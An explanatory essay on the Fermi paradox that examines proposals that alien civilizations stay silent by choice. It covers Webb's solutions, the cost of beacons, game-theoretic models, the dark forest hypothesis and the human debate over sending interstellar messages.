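# Do Aliens Exist but Choose Silence? A Proposed Answer to the Fermi Paradox

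## What does it mean to say that aliens choose silence?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that other civilizations are common and the lack of any evidence of them. A civilization, here, is a society able to send or receive signals between stars. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1950. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with first stating it as a paradox, in 1975. Planets are common, the same physics and chemistry hold everywhere, and life appeared early in Earth's history. Rocky planets in the Galaxy are about 7 billion years old on average, so if technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, a typical civilization should have a head start of about 2.5 billion years on humanity. Yet the search for extraterrestrial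 intelligence (SETI), which mostly listens for signals, has found no other civilizations.

Some answers to the Fermi paradox propose that alien civilizations exist and could signal across interstellar distances, but decide not to. A civilization that lacks the transmitters has not chosen silence, and neither has one that is signalling on a frequency nobody on Earth has searched.

### Where Stephen Webb puts the idea

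The physicist Stephen Webb's *Where Is Everybody?* (2002) sorts fifty answers to Fermi's question into three groups: aliens are here, they exist but have not communicated, or they do not exist. The fiftieth is Webb's own view, that humanity is alone. The second edition (2015) has seventy-five answers in much the same groups, and it splits chosen silence between two entries. Solution 31, "Everyone is Listening, No One is Transmitting", is mostly about the resources and risk involved in transmitting, while Solution 32, "They Have No Desire to Communicate", is about motive. Both are among the forty solutions in which aliens exist but nobody has yet seen or heard from them.

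The zoo scenario, in which extraterrestrials know of Earth and deliberately avoid contact with it, is Solution 7, grouped with the answers that say aliens are or were here. That grouping suits the question of where aliens are better than the question of why they are quiet, since the aliens in the zoo scenario also choose silence. In *Solving Fermi's Paradox*, Duncan Forgan instead classes the scenario as an "uncommunicative" solution, in the same part of the book as a chapter on quiet aliens. Within that chapter, Forgan separates "They Do Not Communicate" from the possibilities that aliens use a different frequency, use a different method, or send messages that humans fail to understand.

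Webb's list also includes explanations in which aliens do not choose silence. In Solutions 25 to 30, aliens may well be signalling, but humans listen in the wrong way, look at the wrong part of the sky or give up too soon. Solution 30 describes a model by Reginald Smith, an amateur scientist, in which a civilization broadcasts in every direction for a time *L* and then stops, and its signal is too faint to detect beyond a distance *D*. If *L* is a thousand years and *D* is a thousand light years, contact becomes likely only if our region of the Galaxy holds at least a thousand civilizations. If it held five hundred, humanity would probably never know about them, even if each had broadcast for a thousand years. In other solutions in the book, nobody can signal because intelligent species destroy themselves or never develop high technology.

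### Which absences a decision not to signal would explain

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) lists four kinds of evidence we might expect from a Galaxy-spanning civilization: an artificial beacon, large-scale engineering such as a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of energy collectors around a star, which would glow with waste heat), artifacts in the solar system, and extraterrestrials on Earth itself. A decision not to signal explains the absence of a beacon, which is a signal sent deliberately so that strangers will notice it.

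Choosing not to send messages does much less to explain the absence of other technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology, whether intended or not. One is leakage, the radio emission that escapes into space as a by-product of other uses. A society that sends no greetings would still leak unless it also changed its broadcasting and radar, or had moved on to other technology for unrelated reasons. (Webb notes that human leakage is already shrinking as cable takes over.) Waste heat is even harder to avoid, because any society that uses a star's energy has to release the heat somewhere.

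A civilization might also try to hide these. Crawford supposes that a sufficiently advanced one could avoid leaving artifacts and could disguise much of its activity as natural astrophysics, but doubts that it could do anything about its dust. Mining asteroids and abandoning large structures would produce enormous amounts of debris. Radiation pressure from the parent star would push the micron-sized particles into interstellar space, and some would drift into the solar system, even past a quarantine around Earth. Crawford suggests looking for them in lunar soil. Concealment on this scale would take far more effort than declining to transmit, and it would need a stronger motive.

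The widest gap concerns visitors. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Michael Hart (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Hart argued that neither distance nor fuel could explain this. To travel at a tenth of the speed of light and slow down again, a ship would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in nuclear fuel, which Hart thought a modest requirement. If settlers went to the hundred nearest stars and their colonies sent out expeditions in turn, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly double that if each colony paused between voyages for about as long as a voyage lasts. Either time is a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's age of around ten billion years.

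Crawford uses the Drake equation to show why this absence is harder to explain than a quiet radio sky. The equation estimates the number of civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying the rate of star formation by several other factors, including the average lifetime of a civilization. If every factor except the lifetime is set to one, one civilization arises each year. If each lasts a thousand years, about a thousand exist today, the nearest is probably several thousand light years away, and radio searches could easily have missed them whether they transmit or not. But about ten billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, and visitors from any of those could have left something behind.

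A civilization that never sends a message might still send ships. Explaining Hart's fact, that there are no aliens on Earth, therefore requires a second assumption: that civilizations also choose not to travel, or at least not to settle. Hart called explanations of this kind sociological and rejected them all because each would have to hold for every civilization at every stage of its history.

### The motives in Solution 32

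Webb concedes that the motives of beings with an entirely different evolutionary history, or of machines that have replaced their makers, may be impossible to understand, but he speculates about them. The first motive he considers is fear. A broadcast reveals a civilization's position and level of technology, so silence could be the best policy if the neighbours might be aggressive. The dark forest hypothesis, on which civilizations hide because any that reveals itself risks destruction, builds on this fear. Webb has no real rebuttal to the argument from fear. Nobody knows whether aliens would think this way, but many humans do, and Webb allows that caution might be general among advanced intelligences.

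Webb argues that a lack of curiosity would not explain alien silence, because a species with no wish to learn how the universe works would hardly develop the technology for interstellar communication. But some human cultures have been isolationist, and Webb wonders whether the same outlook is common elsewhere. Isolationism seems a better motive, because a society can be inventive and still want nothing to do with foreigners.

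Webb discusses indifference at the greatest length. The usual argument is that advanced civilizations would be so far beyond us that we could teach them nothing, and that they would no more want to communicate with us than we want to communicate with insects. Webb disputes both points. Physics is the same everywhere and comparatively easy, so aliens would not need to ask us about electromagnetism, but ethics, religion and art are hard, and a superior mind might find the human versions a worthy puzzle. And biologists have gone to great lengths to decode insect communication, including the dance of the honeybee, the pheromones of ants and the flashes of fireflies. Webb adds that indifference to primitive creatures like us would not explain why we see no sign of advanced civilizations dealing with one another.

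That last point is strong, but the comparison with bees is less convincing. Most biologists who study the honeybee's dance don't try to communicate with the bees, and an alien interested in human religion could study it just by watching. Webb's reply gives a reason to expect superior beings to pay attention to us, but the paradox is about why we have received no message.

A kinder motive is that the aliens want to spare us an inferiority complex and are waiting until humanity has something to contribute. Webb rejects this with an argument from Frank Drake, the radio astronomer behind the Drake equation. People deal with superior minds all their lives, first as children with parents and teachers and later as readers of great authors and scientists. Someone who finds that they will never write like Shakespeare is disappointed but carries on. Webb sees no reason why societies should be more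 fragile, although contact between human societies has sometimes done much more harm than disappointment.

Aliens might also stay silent because a reply could take thousands of years to arrive, and a conversation in which nobody lives to hear the answer may not appeal to them. Webb responds that one-way communication is ordinary, since people still read Homer. But this example, too, only shows the benefit to the receiver. Homer had an audience close at hand and needed no extra effort to reach modern readers, while a civilization considering a beacon would have to spend resources now on listeners it will never meet. Webb also mentions spiritual fulfilment at home, a belief that only ethically advanced species should venture out, and the possibility that aliens just can't be bothered. He objects that the whole list requires an unlikely uniformity of motive among civilizations.

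### What a beacon costs

Solution 31 gives a motive for silence that requires no guesswork about alien psychology. Transmitting takes much more power than listening. A transmitter of power *P* that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere, so a receiver at distance *d* gets *P*/(4π*d*²) per unit of area, and reaching ten times as far takes a hundred times the power. Webb estimates that sending a narrowband signal in all directions that a small antenna could pick up at 100 light years would take more than the world's entire installed electricity-generating capacity, and 100 light years is a short distance compared with the size of the galaxy.

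A beam needs far less power to reach the same distance. If a transmitter concentrates the same power into a solid angle Ω, a receiver inside the beam gets *P*/(Ω*d*²), which is stronger by a factor of 4π/Ω, but the beam covers a share of the sky smaller by the same factor. Webb notes that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, a giant dish that has since collapsed, could have reached an identical telescope on the far side of the Galaxy if someone had known where to aim. Everyone might therefore wait for someone else to transmit. Webb compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off.

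Webb doubts that the energy needed for a beacon would deter advanced civilizations. On astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev's scale, a Type II civilization commands the energy of a star, and a Type III civilization commands the energy of a galaxy, of which a beacon would use a tiny fraction. A civilization could also signal with lasers. Present-day lasers can produce a pulse that briefly outshines the Sun, and an advanced civilization could presumably produce a pulse billions of times brighter than its own star. A fairly small optical telescope with an electronic detector would register it. Because the beam is extremely narrow and each star will have moved by the time the light arrives, the sender needs a list of planetary systems with exact positions and velocities. Human space missions such as Hipparcos, Kepler and Gaia have already started compiling such lists.

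Much of this reply depends on there being very rich civilizations, and Corbet thinks there may be none. Under the principle of "radical mundanity", Corbet prefers the least extreme explanation that physics allows: a modest number of civilizations whose technology levels off a little above ours and well short of Type II. The energy a beacon uses would still matter to them, since it has to run until someone evolves who can notice it. If that takes about as long as a probe needs to cross the Galaxy, Corbet asks why they wouldn't send the probe, which can report back. Corbet allows that a beacon far from home could draw on energy with no other use, but sees little motive to keep even that running for millions of years. This objection is weaker against Webb's lasers than against Webb's Type III civilizations, because a sender who already has a target list can pulse a laser occasionally, using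 little energy.

### Recent proposals, and quietness that nobody chose

Corbet also explains the absence of alien probes as a choice. Civilizations that explore would keep finding others stuck at the same plateau. After a certain number of encounters, which Corbet labels *N*<sub>ennui</sub>, they would stop exploring because another encounter would not be worth the time or the danger of self-replicating probes running out of control. Humanity, which has not even reached the plateau, would interest them even less. Corbet admits that this is probably the weakest part of the argument, since it requires either enough civilizations for boredom to set in or a general unwillingness to send replicating probes.

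The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that culture will restrain intelligent species from expanding rapidly, according to Astronomy's *Why we aren’t alone in the universe — but might as well be* (2024). They will see that their populations would outgrow the supply of suitable planets, leading to conflict with weapons worse than any that humans have. They will therefore develop cultural and political forces that limit growth, much as birth rates on Earth tend to fall with prosperity, and each will keep to a small part of the Galaxy. This is nearly the opposite of Webb's Solution 32. It would explain Hart's fact, because civilizations would decide not to settle the Galaxy, but it doesn't explain the lack of beacons, because a civilization that stays small can still run a transmitter.

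*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) also treats fear as a reason for silence, but for societies living aboard vessels that move at almost the speed of light. Time passes slowly on board, so the travellers would see dangerous rivals emerge quickly elsewhere. They would also struggle to dodge an attack, because a vessel accelerating at 10 m/s² could shift its path sideways by less than 50,000 km in a year of Galactic time, which the people on board would experience as less than an hour. The paper concludes that they would have to stay undetectable, but that the same vulnerability would give them a motive to destroy possible enemies first. This argument gives societies that stay on planets little reason for silence.

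*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) gives the decision to be quiet almost no role. It responds to Sergey Popov, who argued in May 2026 that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in Galactic expansion undertaken for prestige or romance. Popov's aliens therefore stay at home by choice, although AI makes that choice for them. Ivliev accepts that AI would reject empires but thinks it would still want backups. Once AI-run industry can maintain and extend itself away from the home planet, launching a backup would take little of its energy. A 10 kg probe moving at 1% of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collector in space produces in a few hours. Ivliev writes the condition for sending backups as *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance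 per billion years of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilization confined to one place, *V* is the value the civilization puts on its own survival, and *c* is the cost of the programme. The inequality is rough, since it needs *V* and *c* in the same units and treats the backup as certain to work, but *c* is so small that the conclusion does not depend on fine detail.

Such an expansion would be hard to see because the probes are light, hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and give off little heat. This quietness is mostly a by-product of doing the job carefully and with few resources, though choice still plays a small part, since Ivliev includes low detectability among the things an AI might aim for. Probes could cross the Galactic disk in about ten million years, and Ivliev expects that even discreet ones would have left some artifact in or near the solar system. Ivliev infers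 from the lack of any that probably no old civilization within reach of us ever expanded this way.

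## Could fear and cost keep every civilization quiet?

Webb compares waiting for someone else to transmit to the prisoner's dilemma. Whether that comparison holds depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. In *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, de Vladar (2012) represented those gains and losses with symbols and used game theory to work out when, and how often, a civilization should broadcast.

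### Two games that differ in one payoff

Two civilizations, ours and another, each choose between searching only (S) and searching while also broadcasting (SB), without knowing what the other will do. Broadcasting costs *c*. Hearing the other side is worth 1, and mutual contact is worth *ρ*. A belligerent civilization that hears us while staying hidden can exploit us, in which case we lose a further *e*, which is much larger than *c*. Our payoffs are as follows.

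| We choose | They choose | Payoff if they are friendly | Payoff if they are belligerent |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | 0 | 0 |
| S | SB | 1 + *c* | 1 + *c* |
| SB | S | −*c* | −*c* − *e* |
| SB | SB | *ρ* | *ρ* |

(Hearing a signal without sending one pays 1 + *c* because de Vladar counts the money we saved by not transmitting as a gain.)

If the other side only searches, we get 0 by searching and lose *c* or *c* + *e*, depending on the game, by broadcasting, so we should only search too. The same reasoning applies to the other side. Mutual silence is therefore a Nash equilibrium in both games, because neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Among friendly civilizations, the cost of transmitting is enough to produce this equilibrium, even without fear.

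De Vladar calls the belligerent game a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that mutual silence is its only equilibrium. That is right only if *ρ*, the value of contact, is less than 1 + *c*. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even when the other cooperates. Here, defecting means staying silent while the other side broadcasts, which yields 1 + *c*, while broadcasting too yields *ρ*. If *ρ* is greater than 1 + *c*, the best reply to a broadcast is to broadcast. Mutual broadcasting is then a second equilibrium, and both sides prefer it to silence. The paper's own worked example uses *c* = 1 and *ρ* = 200, which puts *ρ* far above the threshold of 2.

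The cost of exploitation has no effect on this, because it arises only when one side broadcasts and the other does not. Fear does change which choice looks safe. Take *c* = 1, *ρ* = 200 and *e* = 1,000, and suppose the other side is as likely to broadcast as not. Searching is worth 1 on average, while broadcasting is worth 99.5 if the other civilization is friendly and −400.5 if it is belligerent. Game theorists call the choice that does better at these even odds risk-dominant. Silence is risk-dominant among belligerents, but it is only one of two stable outcomes.

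De Vladar's payoff for mutual broadcasting, however, generously assumes that two belligerent civilizations, once they can hear each other, would settle into something like a cold war and exchange only limited information. If a belligerent neighbour would exploit us whether or not it was broadcasting itself, we would have to subtract *e* from this payoff as well. With *e* = 1,000, silence would then be the only equilibrium after all.

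### How often to broadcast

In practice we would not know which kind of civilization we were dealing with. Let *r* be the share of civilizations that are friendly and *q* the share that broadcast. Searching earns *q*(1 + *c*) on average, while broadcasting earns *qρ* − (1 − *q*)(*c* + *e*(1 − *r*)). The two are equal when *q* reaches

*q*<sup>∗</sup> = (*e*(1 − *r*) + *c*) / (*e*(1 − *r*) + *ρ* − 1).

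With the same numbers as before, *q*<sup>∗</sup> is about 0.72 if half of all civilizations are friendly and 0.34 if nine in ten are. (The paper's table of average payoffs multiplies *e* by *r* instead of 1 − *r*, which would make *r* the belligerent share, but the formula and the graph drawn from it treat *r* as the friendly share.) The threshold is a tipping point, because a civilization does better by broadcasting than by staying silent only when the share of civilizations broadcasting is above *q*<sup>∗</sup>. Even if every civilization were friendly, *q*<sup>∗</sup> would be about 0.005, so a silent galaxy would stay silent until roughly one civilization in two hundred began to transmit.

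We don't know *r* or *q* either. De Vladar treats all their combinations as equally likely and looks for a frequency of broadcasting that gives the same average result whether or not we live in a galaxy where broadcasting is worthwhile. That frequency is about 2(*c* + 1)/*e* if *ρ* is below *e*/6, and zero if *ρ* is above *e*/6. A civilization that follows this rule broadcasts less as contact becomes more valuable, which de Vladar admits is counter-intuitive. In the example above, *ρ* is 200 and *e*/6 is about 167, so a civilization following the rule would never broadcast.

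The rule is a hedge and does not maximize the average payoff. If all combinations of *r* and *q* are equally likely, broadcasting has a higher average payoff than searching only when *ρ* exceeds 1 + 2*c* + *e*/2. A civilization that cared only about its average payoff would always broadcast above that value and never below it, which is roughly the reverse of the paper's advice.

For a rough estimate, de Vladar sets *c* + 1 at between 100 million and 1 billion euros, and *e* at 10 trillion, ten times a common figure for the cost of the Iraq War. A civilization should then message between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the stars it surveys. The rule leads to total silence only if the reward for contact is high. If the reward were lower and others reasoned in the same way, the Galaxy would be very quiet but not silent. For example, if 10,000 civilizations each messaged one star in 10,000, they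 would send an average of one message to each star.

In the model, each pair of civilizations plays once, so nobody replies, retaliates or earns a reputation. De Vladar notes that in the friendly game a single broadcast might prompt others to broadcast, but a one-shot game can't show this. The model also assumes that both sides face the same costs, although any civilization we met would probably be much older than ours. An old and powerful civilization might find transmitting trivial and have nothing to fear from anyone who heard it. Both *c* and *e* would then be close to zero, and neither cost nor fear would keep it quiet.

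### From exploitation to extinction

The dark forest hypothesis replaces the ten-trillion-euro price with a stronger deterrent, the risk of extinction. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, in which the sociologist Luo Ji starts from two axioms: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep expanding while the total matter in the universe stays the same.

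The argument depends mostly on two further ideas. The first is a "chain of suspicion". Civilizations light years apart cannot check each other's intentions, and each knows that the other can't, so even a peaceful one has to worry that a peaceful neighbour will attack out of fear. The second is a "technological explosion". A weak civilization might overtake a strong one in less time than a message takes to go there and back, so the strong one cannot safely ignore it or wait to learn more. Luo Ji concludes that any civilization that finds another should destroy it, and that everyone should therefore hide.

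Others proposed much of this before Liu. *Where to Search For Life* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek paper that treats science fiction as evidence, finds the forest image as early as 1945, in Murray Leinster's work. The cosmologist Edward Harrison argued in 1981 that a species that had mastered its self-destructive tendencies might think it prudent to destroy any rival bent on expansion. David Brin's 1983 survey of explanations for the silence included "deadly probes", machines that copy themselves and wipe out new civilizations. Greg Bear's 1987 novel *The Forge of God* added the idea that the survivors have learned to keep quiet, comparing humanity to an infant lost in the woods whose crying attracts wolves.

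### The Hobbesian trap

The chain of suspicion depends on civilizations being unable to reassure each other, and *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) offers a reason why they might be. According to an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from their use in a context, so people can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers. Interstellar messages come without context, and replies take too long for real interaction. Two civilizations could exchange signals for centuries without either being able to tell the other that it means no harm. Each might then attack because it fears that the other will, a situation known as a Hobbesian trap.

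They model this as a two-player Cold War game in which war is the risk-dominant outcome. They conclude that the location of an alien civilization would be dangerous information, but Dam (2026) notes in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that they also say it "might be premature" to decide that we should strike first.

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated a strong civilization and a weaker one that might overtake it. When attacking carried no penalty, the strong one always attacked. When attacking carried a moral penalty, a tenth as bad as being destroyed, and each side knew that the other felt it and could reason, the strong one never attacked and the weak one hid at most 8% of the time. When each side instead thought the other was equally likely to have scruples or not, the strong one attacked up to 23% of the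 time and the weak one hid 31% to 50% of the time. The margin of error on the attack rate is nearly 25 points, so the increase in hiding is better supported. However, both sides know each other's location from the start, and hiding only masks how advanced a civilization is, so the result is more relevant to concealing strength than to not broadcasting.

### Why hiding is easier to justify than shooting

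In Liu's argument, civilizations should both hide and shoot, but these two conclusions need quite different assumptions. Ou (2026) rebuilt the argument as a game in *Dark Forest Theory* and checked the proofs by computer. Liu's two axioms alone do not produce a dark forest, because civilizations that could verify each other's intentions, or whose strikes almost always failed, could live in peace in the same finite universe. The formal model does not use the axiom about finite matter, so fear of attack can be enough even without competition for resources. This somewhat weakens one of the objections in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* (Andrews, 2025), that civilizations so far apart would have no need to compete for resources.

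Suppose that two civilizations have found each other. Let *s* be the chance that a strike succeeds, *f* the chance that the other side strikes, *M* the loss from extinction and *K* the cost of a strike. A civilization that waits expects to lose *fsM*. One that strikes first is in danger only if it fails and the target shoots back, so it expects to lose (1 − *s*)*sM* + *K*. Striking is better when

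*f* > 1 − *s* + *K*/(*sM*).

The right-hand side never falls below 1 − *s*, however large *M* becomes. If strikes succeed 90% of the time, a civilization should shoot when it thinks the other is more than about 10% likely to shoot. If they succeed 30% of the time, it should wait unless that chance is above 70%. Even the threat of extinction doesn't always justify shooting, because a failed strike can lead to extinction too.

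Ou also shows that the chain of suspicion may stop. Suppose 10% of civilizations strike regardless of the danger. If every peaceful civilization struck with a probability equal to the danger it feared, the danger would rise from 10% to 19%, then to 27%, and on towards certainty. But if peaceful civilizations strike only when the danger exceeds 40%, none of them strike at 10%, and the danger stays there.

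Hiding requires much less. It is the better choice when the extra chance of detection from broadcasting, multiplied by the extra chance of destruction after detection and by *M*, exceeds the benefits of contact plus the burden of hiding. If *M* is large enough, a few hostile civilizations are enough to justify hiding. This is the most robust part of the dark forest argument, but it depends on treating extinction as almost infinitely bad. The same reasoning would rule out any activity that made extinction even very slightly more likely, and humans do not live that way. The astronomer Seth Shostak told Andrews that nobody has given the slightest thought to switching off radars because they might be dangerous.

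### Does a strike give the attacker away?

In a dark forest universe, a civilization that attacks another may reveal its own location. In 2013 Janne Korhonen argued that an attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies its target, hits it and destroys it, and no undetected civilization retaliates. In an example of Korhonen's that Dam quotes, the attacker is 95% confident of each of these four conditions, which still leaves about a 19% chance of punishment. Under Chao Yu's 2015 revision of the dark forest rule, civilizations still hide but don't attack, because more advanced civilizations might be watching.

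Dam calculates how much unseen civilizations weaken the case for striking a neighbour. In one example, a civilization knows its neighbour will keep attacking. It has a 90% chance of surviving each time step if nobody attacks it. Its own strikes succeed 90% of the time, and the neighbour's attacks succeed 99% of the time. If nobody else intervenes over three steps, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen civilization might punish the strike, or help a civilization that held back. Striking is guaranteed to be the better choice, regardless of the civilization's other beliefs about outsiders, only if it puts the chance that one of them acts at 44.5% or less. Over two hundred further steps, that limit drops to 3.9%.

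These limits assume that outsiders might be close enough to respond quickly, and are higher if the nearest outsiders are known to be far away. Under the proof, a rule against ever striking first is no safer, because outsiders could also punish a civilization for doing nothing.

Ou's simulations gave mixed results. In one, a hundred civilizations, a tenth of them hostile, pass on their strategies if they survive. Broadcasting fell from 70% to at most 5% in all twelve runs, but striking on sight also died out among the non-hostile civilizations, even though strikes worked 70% of the time. Most victims had never found their attackers, so killing them did little to protect the attackers, while failed or visible strikes put the attackers at risk. In a second simulation, civilizations grow at different rates and reason about their choices. Peaceful civilizations struck 68% of those they found that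 were at least five times smaller, but only 1% of their equals. Making strikes easier to see cut the overall strike rate from 36% to 14%, and making them require a hundred times more resources nearly ended them.

The risk of exposure is therefore a good objection to attacks between equals, but a weaker one where the strong can easily destroy the weak. It is a weak objection to silence, since it gives the hunters a reason to keep quiet too.

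### Can a living planet hide?

Silence protects a civilization only if nothing else would reveal it. The Noahpinion post *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* objects that Liu's story relies on an unstated technological assumption that civilizations are naturally hidden. Andrews similarly argues that Earth's everyday radio transmissions were leaking into space long before anyone thought about the danger, and that some aliens who tried to suppress theirs would presumably do it badly.

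A civilization would find it harder to hide its planet's atmosphere than to stop transmitting. Earth's air has contained substantial oxygen for around two billion years. Astronomers elsewhere in the Galaxy with large enough telescopes could detect that oxygen in the planet's spectrum, which would give them good reason to suspect life, though not technology. A defender of the dark forest hypothesis can reply that living planets may be common and civilizations rare, so hunters might attack only where they detect technology. In that case, radio silence would still help a civilization avoid attack.

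But this reply fits badly with the technological explosion. A hunter 50,000 light years away who looks at Earth today sees it in the Stone Age, and a strike at the speed of light would take another 50,000 years to arrive. If hunters fear sudden progress as much as Liu's argument requires, they should not wait for a radio signal before attacking a planet with life. Either they are less afraid than the argument supposes, or no hunter has been within reach of Earth for a very long time.

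### How many hunters would it take?

The threat does not require every civilization to attack. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses a situation from Liu's novels in which many civilizations would each like a newly discovered planet destroyed, but would prefer that another bore the cost of the strike. In this "volunteer's dilemma", each is less likely to act as the number of possible volunteers grows. But the chance that at least one acts approaches 1 minus the ratio of the strike's cost to the value of the planet's destruction, according to the result that Dam quotes. If a strike costs a tenth of what it is worth, the planet's chance of escape is about 10%, even if each potential attacker is very unlikely to fire. This assumes that all of them want the planet gone.

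Distance makes scattered hunters less effective. A hunter 5,000 light years from a new broadcaster hears nothing for 5,000 years, and even a strike at the speed of light takes another 5,000 to arrive. By then the broadcasts have spread 10,000 light years in every direction, and destroying the transmitter does not stop the signals already sent. To keep the sky quiet by force, hunters would have to be close to almost every star.

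Brin's deadly probes could silence every civilization. Crawford told Andrews that the nightmare scenario is a single civilization that once decided to destroy any planet where it found life or technology, and that this would explain the Fermi paradox. One such civilization could be enough if its probes spread as fast as Hart's settlers. But Earth has shown signs of life for two billion years and has leaked radio for about a century, so it should have been among the first places to attract that civilization's attention. The probes might have overlooked us or be waiting for something more, but either explanation makes them less able to silence everyone else.

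In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) also start from Earth's survival, but they reject much of the pessimism of the Hobbesian trap. They argue that if we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more that we had not found. Since none of them has destroyed us, something may be restraining them, and if both sides drew this conclusion, neither would need to strike first. The argument doesn't specify the restraint, but Jebari suggested to Andrews that it could be a galactic empire that keeps order, or just the difficulty of fighting across interstellar distances. This is an attractive argument for peace, but it undermines fear as an explanation of silence, because civilizations that trust the restraint have less reason to hide.

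Civilizations might go on hiding if they did not know about the mechanism, or if they worked out the dangers by pure reasoning, as Luo Ji does. If they had to learn from experience, some would broadcast first. In Ou's second simulation, newcomers begin by broadcasting because they have seen nothing to make them afraid. Most older civilizations hide because they have watched others die, though a median of 10% still broadcast. Only about 13% of the newcomers last a hundred steps, and most of the rest die before finding anyone.

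## What does the human dispute over sending messages show?

Humanity is a newcomer and, like the newcomers in Ou's simulation, began transmitting before it had decided whether it should. It is also the only civilization whose decisions about signalling anyone can study. Sending deliberate messages to possible extraterrestrials is called METI, for "messaging extraterrestrial intelligence", and people have argued about it for more than fifty years.

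### What humans have sent

On 16 November 1974, as part of a ceremony to mark its upgrade, the Arecibo telescope beamed 1,679 bits towards M13, a star cluster about 22,000 light years away. The transmission took less than three minutes, and the bits formed simple pictures of the telescope, the solar system, DNA and a human being. According to *Colloquium: Radio astronomy with the Arecibo 305-m telescope* (2026), it was more a demonstration than an attempt to communicate.

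Between 1999 and 2003, the Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev and others used a large dish at Evpatoria, in Crimea, to send messages to fourteen stars within about 70 light years. The first will arrive in 2036. In October 2017 METI International, an organisation headed by Douglas Vakoch, sent a message to Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. The message will arrive in 2030, so a reply could not reach Earth before about 2042.

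Other senders paid less attention to who might be listening. In 2008 NASA sent the Beatles song "Across the Universe" to Polaris, a supergiant star that is a poor place to look for life because it is only about 70 million years old. In *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, Cortellesi (2020) counted sixteen messages to twenty-six targets, and thinks some of the messages were publicity stunts.

### The SETI paradox

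Zaitsev pointed out in *The SETI Paradox* (2006) that searching is futile if every civilization listens and none transmits. By then, humans had run about a hundred search programmes totalling several years of observing time, but had spent only 37 hours sending messages. Zaitsev suggested that other civilizations may also listen but be unwilling to transmit, in which case the sky would be silent because they share our caution.

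To express this, Zaitsev added a factor *f*<sub>m</sub> to the Drake equation, the fraction of civilizations with the necessary technology that actually send messages. Judging from Earth, Zaitsev put *f*<sub>m</sub> close to zero, which makes the number of detectable civilizations close to zero too. But *f*<sub>m</sub> is a share of civilizations, and the 37 hours are a share of one civilization's time. Earth has sent messages, so on a literal reading the only known case gives *f*<sub>m</sub> = 1. Zaitsev gets a value near zero by counting only civilizations that transmit regularly and on purpose. This is reasonable, since a listener would probably miss a few scattered hours, but the result measures how much effort civilizations put into sending and gives little evidence about their caution.

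### The case against sending and the case for it

Opposition began with the Arecibo message. The astronomer and Nobel laureate Martin Ryle protested that aliens might be "malevolent or hungry" and called for an international ban. Stephen Hawking later compared contact to the arrival of European colonizers in indigenous peoples' lands and advised humanity to lie low. Nobody can put a probability on such an outcome. David Brin, whose survey of explanations for the silence included the deadly probes, sees that ignorance as a reason for precaution, just as scientists would handle samples from another planet with extreme care even without evidence of danger.

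Brin also objects that a few enthusiasts would be taking this risk for everyone without asking. In February 2015 a group of SETI researchers, including Andrew Siemion of Berkeley's SETI centre, signed a statement saying that a worldwide discussion must come before any message. The objection about consent is harder to answer than the one about danger, because it holds even if the risk is tiny. Cortellesi, who supports METI, accepts much of this objection and wants to discourage individuals from transmitting on their own. It also matters that nobody can recall a message once it is sent. The beam now on its way to Luyten's Star will continue past the star to whatever lies behind it.

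Some people oppose sending messages for reasons other than fear of aliens. Jill Tarter, a pioneer of SETI, expects that any civilization old enough to reach us will have become cooperative, but she thinks humanity is too young to start transmitting and should keep listening first.

Zaitsev's case for sending messages is partly moral. The sender of an interstellar message will probably learn nothing from it, so Zaitsev saw it as a gift that tells the recipients they are not alone. Zaitsev also argued that a civilization that keeps to itself might die of apathy and isolation. Vakoch makes the more scientific argument that a transmission tests whether an intentional signal will draw a reply. This test would be weak, because if nothing has come back from Luyten's Star by 2042, there may be nobody there, nobody listening, or somebody who prefers not to answer.

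Vakoch has a better argument against people who support listening but oppose sending. He argues that if a search succeeded, nothing could stop many people on Earth from replying, so anyone who backs the search already accepts the risk of contact. Cortellesi similarly replies to Hawking that if humanity is not ready for contact, it should not be searching either. That goes too far, because if we found a civilization that doesn't know about us, we could still choose whether to make contact, while sending a message would leave that choice to whoever received it.

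### Is it too late to hide?

Supporters of METI often argue that aliens could detect us anyway. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated the distance from which a civilization with our present or planned instruments could detect our technology.

| Trace of human technology | Maximum distance (light years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 |
| Deep Space Network (NASA's link to its distant spacecraft) | 65 |
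| Nitrogen dioxide pollution | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

Planetary radar bounces powerful radio beams off asteroids and planets to study them. The radio distances are how far away signals could eventually be detected, since no human signal has had time to travel 12,000 light years. The nitrogen dioxide figure assumes a cloudless planet, pollution at its 1980 peak and 300 hours on a 6-metre space telescope that hasn't been built yet.

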